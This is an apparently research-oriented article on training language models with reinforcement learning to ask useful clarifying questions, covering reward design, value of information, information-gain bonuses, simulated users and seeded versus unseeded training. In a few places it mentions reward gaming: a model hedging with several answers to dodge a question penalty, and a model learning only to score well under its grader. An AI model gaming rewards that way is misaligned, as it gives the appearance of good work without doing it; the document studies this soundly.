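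The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how a particular training run will go. It shows that hard problems exist for every algorithm in the framework, but a given task with poor coverage may still be easy. The policies in the proof are linear in a fixed set of features, roughly like a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The hard case also uses a single prompt, which rules out learning to ask on easy problems and carrying the habit over to harder ones. Foster and colleagues list algorithms for nonlinear policies as perhaps their most important open question. The theorem does not give a minimum ask rate either. It does support the general point that learning a behaviour the starting model rarely produces requires either sampling more or changing the starting model.

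### Choosing between direct training, larger groups and seeding

The table below turns the arithmetic into a rough guide for a run of 2,000 ambiguous problems. Its cut-offs come from the simple model and are not established thresholds. It lists useful-ask rates on ambiguous requests, with responses sampled at the training temperature.

| Useful-ask rate | Groups of 8 with a useful question | Groups of 64 with one | Useful rollouts in the run, groups of 8 | What the model favours |
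|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Over 57% | Nearly all | Over 1,600 | Train directly |
| 1% to 10% | 8% to 57% | 47% to nearly all | 160 to 1,600 | Train directly, with a larger group if the rate stays flat |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.8% to 8% | 6% to 47% | 16 to 160 | Try a larger group in a short pilot, then seed if the rate stays flat |
| Below 0.1% | Under 0.8% | Under 6% | Under 16 | Seed first |

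A model that starts by asking about half the time, as in the PPP study under "Training without examples", is well inside the top row if a fair share of its questions are useful. The boundaries depend on the size of the run. With ten times as many problems, a starting rate of 0.1% yields as many useful questions as 1% does here, and direct training becomes more reasonable. Seeding also requires someone to produce the examples, and the model may copy their flaws, so a trainer near a boundary might reasonably try direct training first.

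The table assumes an exploration problem, so the trainer should first compare rewards to rule out an incentive problem. If the ask rate is high but the useful-ask rate is low, the model already asks often enough, so the seeded examples should show which question to ask.

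## Designing a reward that makes questions worthwhile

Suppose a user's request has four equally likely meanings. The model gets 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If one question reveals the intended meaning, the model gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With a gap that large, training should favour asking as soon as the model tries it. But the gap is easy to lose, and disappears if, for example, the reward covers only the model's next message.

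### What a question is worth

The gap depends on how far the reply narrows down the candidates:

| What the model does | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25% | −0.5 |
| Asks a question that reveals nothing, then guesses | 25% | −0.6 |
| Asks a question that rules out two candidates, then guesses | 50% | −0.1 |
| Asks two questions that each halve the candidates, then answers | 100% | 0.8 |
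| Asks one question that settles the matter, then answers | 100% | 0.9 |

Decision theorists call the gain from a question its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1961 in *Value of Information*. This value is the expected reward of the best answer after each possible user reply, averaged over the replies, minus the expected reward of the best immediate answer. A question is worth asking if this value outweighs the burden of asking it.

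Penalising wrong answers makes asking questions more worthwhile. Right answers score 1 here and wrong answers score −1, so a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and a question that raises its accuracy from p to p′ adds 2(p′ − p). If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, the threshold would be 10 points.

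The question that resolves the uncertainty adds 1.5 to the expected reward, so a penalty of 1.5 for asking it would cancel the gain. If the user gives a useful reply only with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing, the question adds 1.5q. With a penalty of 0.1, asking is still worthwhile when q is above about 7%.

Looking only one question ahead can undervalue asking. Suppose guessing immediately has an expected reward of −0.5, and each question carries a penalty of 0.6 and rules out half of the remaining candidates. One question raises the expected reward to 0 before the penalty and lowers it to −0.6 after, which is worse than guessing. Two questions guarantee a right answer, worth 1, and their combined penalty of 1.2 leaves −0.2, which is better than guessing. Dong and colleagues look one question ahead, as does *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information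 Reasoning* (2026), because it takes much less computation. Training on whole conversations can find the two-question plan, provided that some rollouts ask both questions.

A reply can also be informative without improving the model's answer. Suppose the user means 2019 with probability 90%, and the reply to a question would move that to either 85% or 95%, with equal chances. The model would answer for 2019 in both cases and be right 90% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark around this point. Each task is an optimisation problem, and a solver computes the regret of not knowing each hidden fact, so no human annotator has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

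The stakes of a task also affect how many questions are worth asking. Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so the same gain in accuracy justified ten times the total penalty for asking questions.

### Setting the cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model with this reward:

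reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes the values of α and β. The reward penalizes each word because a model can avoid asking a question by listing several answers, as well as by guessing. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right figure, and there is no penalty for length, a model can give both the 2018 and the 2019 carryforward instead of asking.

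The trained 9-billion-parameter model asked for clarification less often as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it asked 54.8% of the time with no penalty, 42.7% with a 2-point penalty and 18.3% with a 20-point penalty. Stating the penalty in a prompt to models without this training worked less reliably. As the stated penalty rose, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 33.9% to 22.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 23.6% to 49.6%.

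Berant and colleagues finetuned the model on its own best conversations instead of using GRPO. The best conversation about an ambiguous request may be one where the model happened to guess the meaning correctly, so they averaged the reward of each strategy, such as answering at once or asking first, over all the meanings of the request. They trained only on conversations that followed the best strategy.

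With GRPO, even a tiny penalty for asking a question can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem fail, perhaps because the arithmetic is too hard, and one of them asked a question. Without a penalty, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. With a penalty of 0.1, the rollout that asked scores below the others, and its advantage is −√7, or about −2.65. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion. Early in training, when many groups fail completely, the penalty could therefore suppress asking before the model is good enough to benefit from the replies. Some versions of GRPO, including the one used in *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026), leave out this division, so a small penalty has a small effect.

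In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), looking something up before answering multiplies the model's reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A right answer then earns γ and a wrong one still earns 0, so when every rollout in a group fails, those that gathered information score no worse than the others. Gathering information is worthwhile when γ times the accuracy afterwards is at least the accuracy of answering directly. If γ is 0.9 and the reply to a question guarantees a right answer, the model should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

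All these schemes penalize every question equally, whereas the PPP study described under "Training without examples" accounts for how much effort a question requires from the user.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A reward on the next reply alone cannot credit a question properly, because the benefit comes after the user has replied. In the four-candidate example, if the conversation ends after the model's first message and the grader counts a question as a wrong answer, asking earns −1 and guessing earns −0.5 on average, so training suppresses questions. If the grader instead gives 0 to any message without an answer, asking beats guessing, but "Which year do you mean?" earns no more than "How are you today?" A judge model could estimate how useful the user's reply would be, but the accuracy of that estimate would limit the training.

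Multi-turn training lets a simulated user reply and scores the conversation at the end. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared it with single-turn training, using the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, judge models and scoring rubric for both. In the single-turn version, the assistant wrote the next reply in real conversations between people and chatbots, and the judges scored only that reply. In the multi-turn version, the assistant talked with a simulated user for up to five exchanges, and the judges scored the whole conversation.

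Multi-turn training was better than single-turn training only with a realistic simulator. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the single-turn assistant won 57–63% of comparisons with assistants trained against a language model playing the user. It tied with an assistant trained against a simulator finetuned on real users' messages. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the finetuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-turn one on a 100-point scale, whichever simulator played the user.

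None of these scores measures question asking directly. WildBench can't reward it because the assistant writes only the last reply of a fixed conversation, a setup that also favours the single-turn method. For questions in particular, the case for multi-turn training still depends mostly on the arithmetic.

Scoring a conversation by its final answer can also fail to reward asking if the user corrects wrong answers. In Cook and colleagues' training, a wrong answer leaves the conversation open. Suppose the user responds to a wrong guess by giving the right meaning, and only the final answer counts. A model that guesses first then always earns 1, while a model that asks earns 0.9. Asking is better only if the penalty for each wrong guess is more than about 0.13. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* accounts for this by calculating both the value of asking and the value of acting and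 then being corrected.

### The simulated user

Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants with 283 people. Each person worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained against a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained against the finetuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the one trained against the role-playing model.

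Making the role-playing more realistic, with real opening messages and assigned personalities such as an impatient user, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 55% to 61%. The assistant trained with the finetuned simulator reached 68%. Using a larger model for the role-playing brought no significant gain, while enlarging the finetuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

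Models role-playing as users tend to write clear, cooperative messages, while the finetuned simulator withholds information and is sometimes ambiguous. This probably matters a lot for whether a model learns to ask questions. If the simulated user states everything at the start, or volunteers it a turn later, the model gains nothing by asking. A simulator that understands every question perfectly also makes asking look more useful in training than it will be with people.

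*MIMESIS* (2026) also trains a simulator first, then freezes it while training the assistant with GRPO. The assistant's context includes the user's messages, but the loss excludes them, so the assistant doesn't learn to write them.

### Bonuses for useful questions

Under an ordinary multi-turn reward, every token in a conversation gets the same advantage, so training discourages a good question along with any later mistake. Often every rollout of a problem gets the same reward, which leaves no training signal at all. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened early in training, using five rollouts per problem. It happened in 31–42% of groups on two sets of shorter tasks, and in 76–81% on τ²-Bench, where the model handles long customer-service conversations.

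A question bonus is an extra reward for the question itself. One of the simplest comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*. Their data are professional writing tasks, such as planning a year of mathematics lessons, and the reward works as follows:

1. The model sees the goal of the task and the input material. The recommended procedure and the required format stay hidden.
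2. The model asks a question.
3. A simulated user with access to the hidden text lists the sentences it would cite in its reply.
4. The question earns 1 if that list includes any hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise.
5. The model can ask up to five questions, and then GPT-4o writes the final document from the conversation.

Huang and colleagues chose this over scoring the document because the documents are long, the reference versions are incomplete, and useful questions are rare early in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model met 65% of the requirements on a hidden checklist, compared with 50% before training and 46% after SFT on synthetic dialogues. The average reward stayed near zero for ten training steps, then rose quickly to 0.7 to 0.8 after about 35 steps.

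The reward scores each question separately, so the model can earn a second point by asking for the same hidden sentence again. A broad question is also likely to earn a point because it will probably touch on some hidden sentence. One of the trained model's questions about the mathematics plan was how to create a flexible framework that adapts to "real-time student engagement", which sounds more like a teacher asking for advice than an assistant asking a teacher what the plan needs. The training also can't teach a model *when* to ask, because every task hides something and the prompt tells the model to ask.

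Cao and colleagues reward a question according to the effect of the reply. Their model answers questions about images that depend on missing context. For example, whether a driver may use the left lane depends on the country. The model receives a reward of 0.5 if the reply to its question changes its final answer, and a penalty of 0.3 if it doesn't. Other rewards depend on the question's form, its relevance and its similarity to a question written for the same image. The model also receives the 0.5 when a reply changes a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy is a better test of whether the questions help. On a separate set of image questions, the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter system was 8% without training, 17% with supervised fine-tuning and 35% with reinforcement learning added. A separate classifier determined when the system asked a question, and the reinforcement learning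 used only ambiguous examples.

### Information gain

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps another model predict the right answer. After each question, a frozen reference model, which doesn't change during training, computes the probability of the right answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

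information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Here is the calculation for the carryforward question, with invented probabilities. The user means 2019, and without the user's reply the frozen model gives the 2019 figure a probability of 40%. The policy asks which period the user means, the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 90%. The gain is ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question's reward is 0.24. If the policy instead asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero. CIGAsk clips gains to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying, to limit extreme values.

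Two related methods use the model being trained to score each turn. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* introduces IGPO, a method for search tasks that rewards each turn by how much it increases the policy's own probability of the right answer. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, the calculation averages over the answer's length and treats the score as a fixed number, so training doesn't adjust the weights to change the score directly.

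Kong and colleagues' InfoPO compares the probability of the policy's next message given the real reply to a question with its probability when "No information found" replaces that reply. The larger the difference, the larger the reward for the question. This method can be used where no reference answer exists, but it also rewards questions whose replies send the model in the wrong direction.

InfoPO therefore still needs an outcome reward. The method gives information gain the most weight when all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, and less as the outcomes differ more. Without the outcome reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above its 0.267 before training. With the outcome reward, the information-gain bonus mostly went to sensible questions. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information gain, 59% were questions about a specific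 detail of the task and 12% were generic.

A drawback of scoring with the policy is that the score changes as the policy does. Suppose training makes the policy guess more confidently, so that it assigns the 2019 figure a probability of 80% without the reply. The same question and reply would then score only ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, even though the user's meaning is just as uncertain as before.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the frozen model with the current policy. The ask rate on ambiguous items dropped from 87.3% to 23.3%, and answer accuracy (F1) dropped from 0.795 to 0.607. This is fairly strong evidence for freezing the model in their setup, but it doesn't show that self-scoring fails in general, since InfoPO beat the ordinary GRPO-based methods that Kong and colleagues tried.

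### Deciding when to ask

CIGAsk has a second bonus, which uses labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares rollouts on the same request, so only the differences within a row matter. Asking raises the reward by 0.6 on an ambiguous request and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one. Leaving aside the effect on the answer and GRPO's rescaling, a model that can't distinguish the two should ask if the chance of ambiguity is above one third, so the scheme favours asking even when both kinds of request are equally likely.

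Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without each bonus and tested it on PACIFIC:

| Reward | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Selectivity | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points | 0.736 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points | 0.744 |
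| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points | 0.795 |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase in questions. Information gain mainly improves their quality. Adding information gain to the ambiguity bonus raised F1 from 0.700 to 0.768 in conversations where the model asked a question, but it increased questions on clear items almost as much as on ambiguous ones.

CIGAsk's formula helps explain why information gain alone had so little effect on the ask rate. The method compares each question's gain with the average gain of the questions in its group, so this part of the advantage sums to zero across the questions and shifts probability from worse questions to better ones. If a group contains only one question, its gain equals the average, and it gets no credit from information gain. The ask rate has to rise indirectly, when better questions lead to more right answers and the outcome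 reward reinforces those questions.

The final model asks too often. It asks on 87.3% of ambiguous items and 26.0% of clear ones. Since about 16% of PACIFIC's items are ambiguous, it asks on roughly 36% of all items, and about three in five of its questions are unnecessary. The same recipe did much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked on 81.3% of ambiguous items and only 3.1% of clear ones. The section "How question asking goes wrong during training" covers other causes of over-asking.

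All these results come from one training run per setting, with the same random seed. When Li and colleagues changed the ambiguity bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, F1 fell to about 0.70, below the 0.736 they got with no ambiguity bonus. This is hard to explain except by variation between runs. Adding the ambiguity bonus to the outcome reward raised the ask rate from 8.7% to 76.3%, which is probably too large a change to be due to chance, but differences of a few hundredths in F1 may well be due to chance.

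CIGAsk also depends on the simulated user. In the main experiments, GPT-4o played this part, with instructions to address only what the model asked and to push back on vague questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with two smaller simulators:

| Simulator | Ask rate, ambiguous | Selectivity | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 61.3 points | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 63.6 points | 0.783 |
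| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.2% | 33.2 points | 0.677 |

A check of eight ambiguous cases suggests why. The 7B simulator's replies matched what the user meant in all eight, but the 3B simulator's did in only one. For example, when the policy asked which expense the user meant, the 3B simulator named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question then leads to a wrong answer, so training discourages asking. A trainer can spot this incentive problem by reading a few dozen simulated replies before the run.

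### What a bonus cannot do

Neither of CIGAsk's bonuses can produce the first question. If no rollout in a group asks one, there are no replies to remove, so information gain is zero. Every rollout also receives the same penalty for not asking, which cancels when the advantage is computed.

Once a single rollout asks a question, the ambiguity bonus can turn a negative advantage for asking into a positive one. Suppose that on an ambiguous request, one of eight rollouts asks but still gets the answer wrong, while three of the other seven guess right. Under the outcome reward alone, the rollout that asked has an advantage of −0.77. With the bonus, it gets a reward of 0.3, while the right guesses get 0.7 and the wrong ones −0.3, so its advantage is +0.32. Training now makes asking more likely even though the question didn't help this time. This is useful while the model is still learning to use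 replies, but it can also give a poor question a positive advantage.

CIGAsk did have questions to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues finetuned the model for 84 steps on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. They then measured an ask rate of zero, but they used greedy decoding, whereas training used five rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1. The run with the outcome reward alone still reached an ask rate of 8.7% on ambiguous items, so questions must have appeared in rollouts without any bonus.

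Before SFT, Qwen2.5-7B also asked questions when the prompt let it choose between asking and answering. It asked on 32.9% of ambiguous items and 41.0% of clear ones, so it was not reserving questions for the items that needed them. SFT seems to have made asking less likely than answering without removing it. Li and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a bonus can make an occasional behaviour common, but they don't show that it can produce a behaviour the model never exhibits.

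Kong and colleagues state the same limit for InfoPO. They trained without prior SFT but assume that the starting model already produces some useful actions, and they note that no bonus of this kind can help if every rollout is useless. If a model almost never asks questions, the trainer has to change what the model samples, for instance with larger groups, seeding, or the methods under "Prompting, hints and novelty rewards".

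## Training without examples

Reinforcement learning can teach an ordinary chat model to ask better questions without demonstrations. In the clearest successes, though, the model already asked often before training, and the setup included cues to ask. A run is unseeded if the trainer doesn't finetune the model on examples of asking questions before reinforcement learning begins. It is unprompted if nothing in the prompt, the tools or the permitted outputs suggests asking. The runs below are unseeded, but none is clearly unprompted.

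Even an unseeded model has a history. Its developer has already trained it to follow instructions, perhaps on data that included clarifying questions.

### Starting from an ask rate of 50%

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes no supervised stage before the reinforcement learning of Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model. The method, PPP, trains the model to find the functions in a codebase that need to change to fix a bug, and to answer hard research questions by searching documents. A language model made each request vague, cutting the software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano simulates the user and has the full request, and the model being trained can ask it questions through a tool called ask_user.

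Before training, the model asked at least one question on 50% of the vague software requests and 51% of the vague research requests. After training with GRPO, those rates rose to 100% and 85%. The model still rarely asked questions when the request was precise, so it had learned to be somewhat selective.

The untrained model asked a question in half of its rollouts. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain a question, so the model had no trouble discovering that it could ask. But it must have asked useful questions in well under half of its rollouts, because giving it the tool for asking brought no gain. Questions had plenty of room to help, since F1 on the software task without the tool was 64.5 for precise requests and 44.1 for vague ones.

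The reward has three parts:

- **Task:** up to 1 for finding the right functions or the right answer.
- **Questions:** a bonus of 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the full request. The model loses 0.1 for each question that the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require work, such as reading code.
- **Preferences:** a bonus of 0.05 for respecting the user's stated preferences, and a penalty for ignoring them.

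Eleven of the twelve preferences used in training concern questions. One simulated user wants at least three questions and subtracts a full point for each missing one, so a model that asks this user nothing earns no reward even if it solves the task. Another user subtracts a point if the model asks anything. The training therefore refers to asking questions many times, although it contains no examples of it.

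Sun and colleagues also clip each rollout's total reward to between 0 and 1 when they compute its advantage. A penalty therefore can't push a failed rollout below the other failures, but a bonus can lift it above them. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, one of them asked an easy question, and rollouts without questions earn no bonus. The rollout that asked gets a reward of 0.05 and an advantage of √7, while the others get a reward of 0. The tiny penalty under "Setting the cost" had the opposite effect, discouraging questions whenever a whole group failed.

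The next table shows what happened when Sun and colleagues removed parts of the reward. A session counts as low-effort if the user could easily answer every question, unless the model got a vague request wrong without asking.

| Training | Software F1 | Software, low-effort sessions | Research, right answers | Research, low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
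| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6% | 47.7% |
| No question reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0% | 44.8% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5% | 39.6% |

The task reward alone raised the software score as much as the full reward did, but the question reward improved the model's questions. With it, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and nearly all of the increase came from easy questions. Questions that the user couldn't answer became more common at first, then less common. Without the question reward, the model asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

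Preliminary runs support the same conclusion. With neither bonus nor penalty, the model asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 51% were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good, and adding the bonus raised it to 1.10, with 93% good. Asking evidently became common without a bonus, although the preference reward may have encouraged some of those questions. The question reward mainly kept the model from asking too many questions.

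PPP also includes a task on which the starting model seldom asked questions. When it had to write the whole bug fix instead of just finding the functions, it averaged only 0.1 questions per session, so at most a tenth of sessions contained one. After training only on finding functions, it averaged 1.8 questions per session on the full task. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell slightly on precise ones, from 56% to 53%. A trainer whose model rarely asks questions on the target task could therefore look for an easier task on which it asks often and train there first, which may take less work than writing examples.

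The trained model also asked questions when it worked with people. In a study with 33 programmers, it did so in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases, though some complained that the questions were generic or repetitive.

### Rare questions from a model that always asks

A model can ask many questions and still miss an important one. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to play a doctor in written consultations with simulated patients. They started GRPO from the existing model and describe no supervised stage. The median consultation already lasted about 18 turns before training and about 23 by step 100.

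The training data included 5,000 scenarios with a hidden decisive fact. In one, a woman's lips are swelling because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. If the doctor asks what medication she takes, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug only if the doctor asks specifically for its name or class.

The untrained model was worst at asking about patients' social circumstances and lifestyle, where it averaged 1.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training raised this to 2.64. Its score for asking about exposures, such as recent travel, rose from 2.27 to 3.39. In a set of cases with difficult patients, it missed a critical question in 65.5% of cases before training and 43.5% after.

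This is fairly good evidence that unseeded training can make rare questions more common, but the reward had to include a check for them. A language model graded each consultation on several dimensions, including whether the doctor had covered social history, medication, symptoms and exposures. History-taking made up a ninth of the main reward. In the difficult cases, the doctor also lost 2 points for missing a critical question, and a perfect consultation scored only 3. The untrained model's average of 1.31 means some of its consultations scored above the minimum, so GRPO probably had some better examples to reinforce.

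History-taking improved for about 75 steps and then levelled off, with the model still failing to ask many critical questions. Liévin and colleagues added a length penalty that began at 30 turns because the model otherwise worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

The same grading scheme produced both the training reward and these test scores, so the model may have learned only to score well under that scheme. Somewhat reassuringly, clinicians found the trained model's information gathering more complete than the original model's in 90.7% of 97 blind comparisons, which used a more elaborate harness.

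### When asking is one of the buttons

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated household robot without demonstrations. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot has to find out which one the user means. At each step, a vision-language model with half a billion parameters either uses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an object, or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size.

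The software blocks every token that would not lead to a valid move, which makes questions much easier to find by chance than in free text. Ramrakhya and colleagues do not report how often the robot asked questions before training. If the untrained robot chose evenly among the 117 options, it would ask on fewer than 1% of its steps, but about 23% of 30-step episodes would contain a question. The researchers also average a move's log-probability over its tokens, because a question would otherwise look unlikely just because it is long.

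They compared several rewards using PPO, which is similar to GRPO but learns to estimate the expected reward instead of averaging over a group. The results below come from homes the robot had not seen in training.

| Training | Task success | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing the task | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for subgoals, such as picking up the right cup | 34.9% | 3.8 |
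| Full reward, including useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Full reward, with asking disabled | 33.7% | 0 |
| SFT on about 40,000 example episodes | 48.2% | 1.5 |

When the robot was rewarded only for finishing the task, it learned nothing. It would have had to search the home, pick the right object and deliver it, all by luck, before receiving any reward. The failure is therefore weak evidence about learning to ask questions in particular.

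The robot rewarded for subgoals asked almost four times as many questions as it needed, but did about as well as one that couldn't ask. Training had plenty of questions to reinforce, but hardly any of them helped. The reward arrived only when the robot reached or picked up the right object, perhaps several steps after the question that identified it.

Rewarding useful questions solved the problem. Before training, another language model, Llama 3, was given the full layout of the home and listed the question sequences that would single out the target. The robot then earned part of a point for each question that matched the list, up to a total of 1. A list of good questions contains much of what a set of demonstrations would, but it has no effect until the robot produces a matching question itself. Ask-to-Act uses no injected examples, but its reward still provides knowledge about what to ask.

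### Common refusals and rare explanations

None of these runs compares a common behaviour with a rare one under the same training. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) does, though it studies a behaviour related to asking questions. Its problems lack information needed to solve them. In one, the model must find x² + y, but y is not defined. The model should write "I don't know" and then explain what is missing, but no user replies.

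The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the prompt allowed it to abstain. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 points for abstaining, 1 point for abstaining with a correct explanation, and nothing for guessing. It lost a point for abstaining on an answerable problem. Correct formatting added another point in every case.

| Method | Abstains on unanswerable problems | Abstains and explains correctly |
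|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No training, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Unseeded training taught the model to abstain almost as often as seeded training did. However, only 13% of the unseeded model's refusals included a correct explanation, compared with 81% of the seeded model's.

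The starting rates could explain the gap. Liang and colleagues sampled five rollouts per problem, so about 39% of groups would contain a refusal at a rate of 9.4%, but only 3% would contain a correct explanation at a rate of 0.6%. The model had an incentive to explain, since a correct explanation more than tripled the reward for abstaining. It was also able to explain before training. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them with an unanswerable problem, raised its rate of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%. Exploration is therefore the most likely obstacle.

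A strict grader made the obstacle worse. Liang and colleagues had a small verifier judge the explanations during training to prevent the model from exploiting the reward. The verifier accepted only 61 of 174 explanations of mathematical problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153. A trainer who estimates the rate of useful asks with a lenient judge and then trains with a strict one will overestimate how many rewarded attempts the model can learn from.

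The run lasted only 100 steps, and the simple model in "How long the search takes" predicts a long flat stretch for a behaviour this rare. More training might have closed some of the gap.

### The case for a supervised start

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against unseeded training and calls a supervised start critical. Qian and colleagues built eight environments in which a model interacts with a simulated user. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of them and kept three for testing. For the supervised start, GPT-4o played both the model and the user, and they selected about 1,000 of the best conversations. They then ran GRPO with and without this start, using groups of eight and a reward that favours early progress. In the travel environment, a question that uncovers a preference earns 0.2 and the best booking earns 1.

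The unseeded models levelled off early. The seeded ones started higher and kept improving, and in some environments the supervised start more than doubled the score. A second reward scheme gave the same pattern. Qian and colleagues chart the comparison by environment but print no scores for the unseeded models and report no ask rates. Their printed scores do show where SFT and reinforcement learning together helped the 4-billion-parameter model:

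| Environment | What the model has to do | Untrained | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Learn preferences and recommend bookings | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Turtle | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Function | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Tau | Handle customer service with tools | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Persuade | Change the user's mind | 0.40 | 0.46 |
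| Intention (test only) | Ask about details missing from a request | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Telepathy (test only) | Guess what the user is thinking of | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Search (test only) | Answer questions with web search | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Intention is the environment most like asking clarifying questions, and the untrained model scored within 4% of the trained one there. Asking is the only move the environment allows, so the model didn't have to discover it. The largest relative gains came in Tau, Function and Travel, where the model has to choose between talking to the user, looking something up and submitting an answer.

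This suggests that models learned more from the supervised start than how to ask questions. Every message has to go through a tool call with two fields, one for the type of move and one for its content. In the customer service environment, the content field of a submitted answer must contain another tool call in a strict format. A model that gets this wrong can't complete the task, however good its questions are. Tau and Travel adapt existing benchmarks and keep their test data and scoring, but even leading closed models did much worse on them once Qian and colleagues added the new interface.

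The example conversations also showed the small models how GPT-4o plays each game and how to keep a conversation going. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model typically earned its last reward after about two turns, and the trained one after about six. UserRL therefore shows that a supervised start can help a lot, but it does not show that the examples of asking caused the improvement.

A third version of the run could separate these explanations by starting with SFT on conversations in the same format but with the questions to the user removed. If that model learned as well as the fully seeded one, the format was the obstacle. It would take less compute to count the malformed tool calls and the questions in the first few hundred rollouts of the unseeded run. Many malformed calls alongside plenty of questions would also suggest that the format was the obstacle.

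UserRL's customer service prompt tells even the unseeded models to "ask clear and specific questions" when they talk to the user, but this hint didn't prevent the early plateau.

### No examples is not the same as no hints

Here are the unseeded runs side by side:

| Study | What suggests asking | Reward for asking | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, software | ask_user tool, user preferences | Bonus for easy questions, penalties for others | 50% ask rate | 100% |
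| Sun and colleagues, research | Same | Same | 51% ask rate | 85% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Role of a doctor | Grades for history-taking | About 18 turns per consultation | About 23 turns |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | One of 117 permitted moves | Up to 1 for useful questions | Not reported | 2.6 times the questions needed |
| Liang and colleagues | Prompt permits abstaining | 0.3 for abstaining, 1 with a correct explanation | 9.4% abstain, 0.6% explain correctly | 65.1% and 8.5% |
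| Qian and colleagues | Tool and prompt | Varies by environment | Not reported | Not reported |

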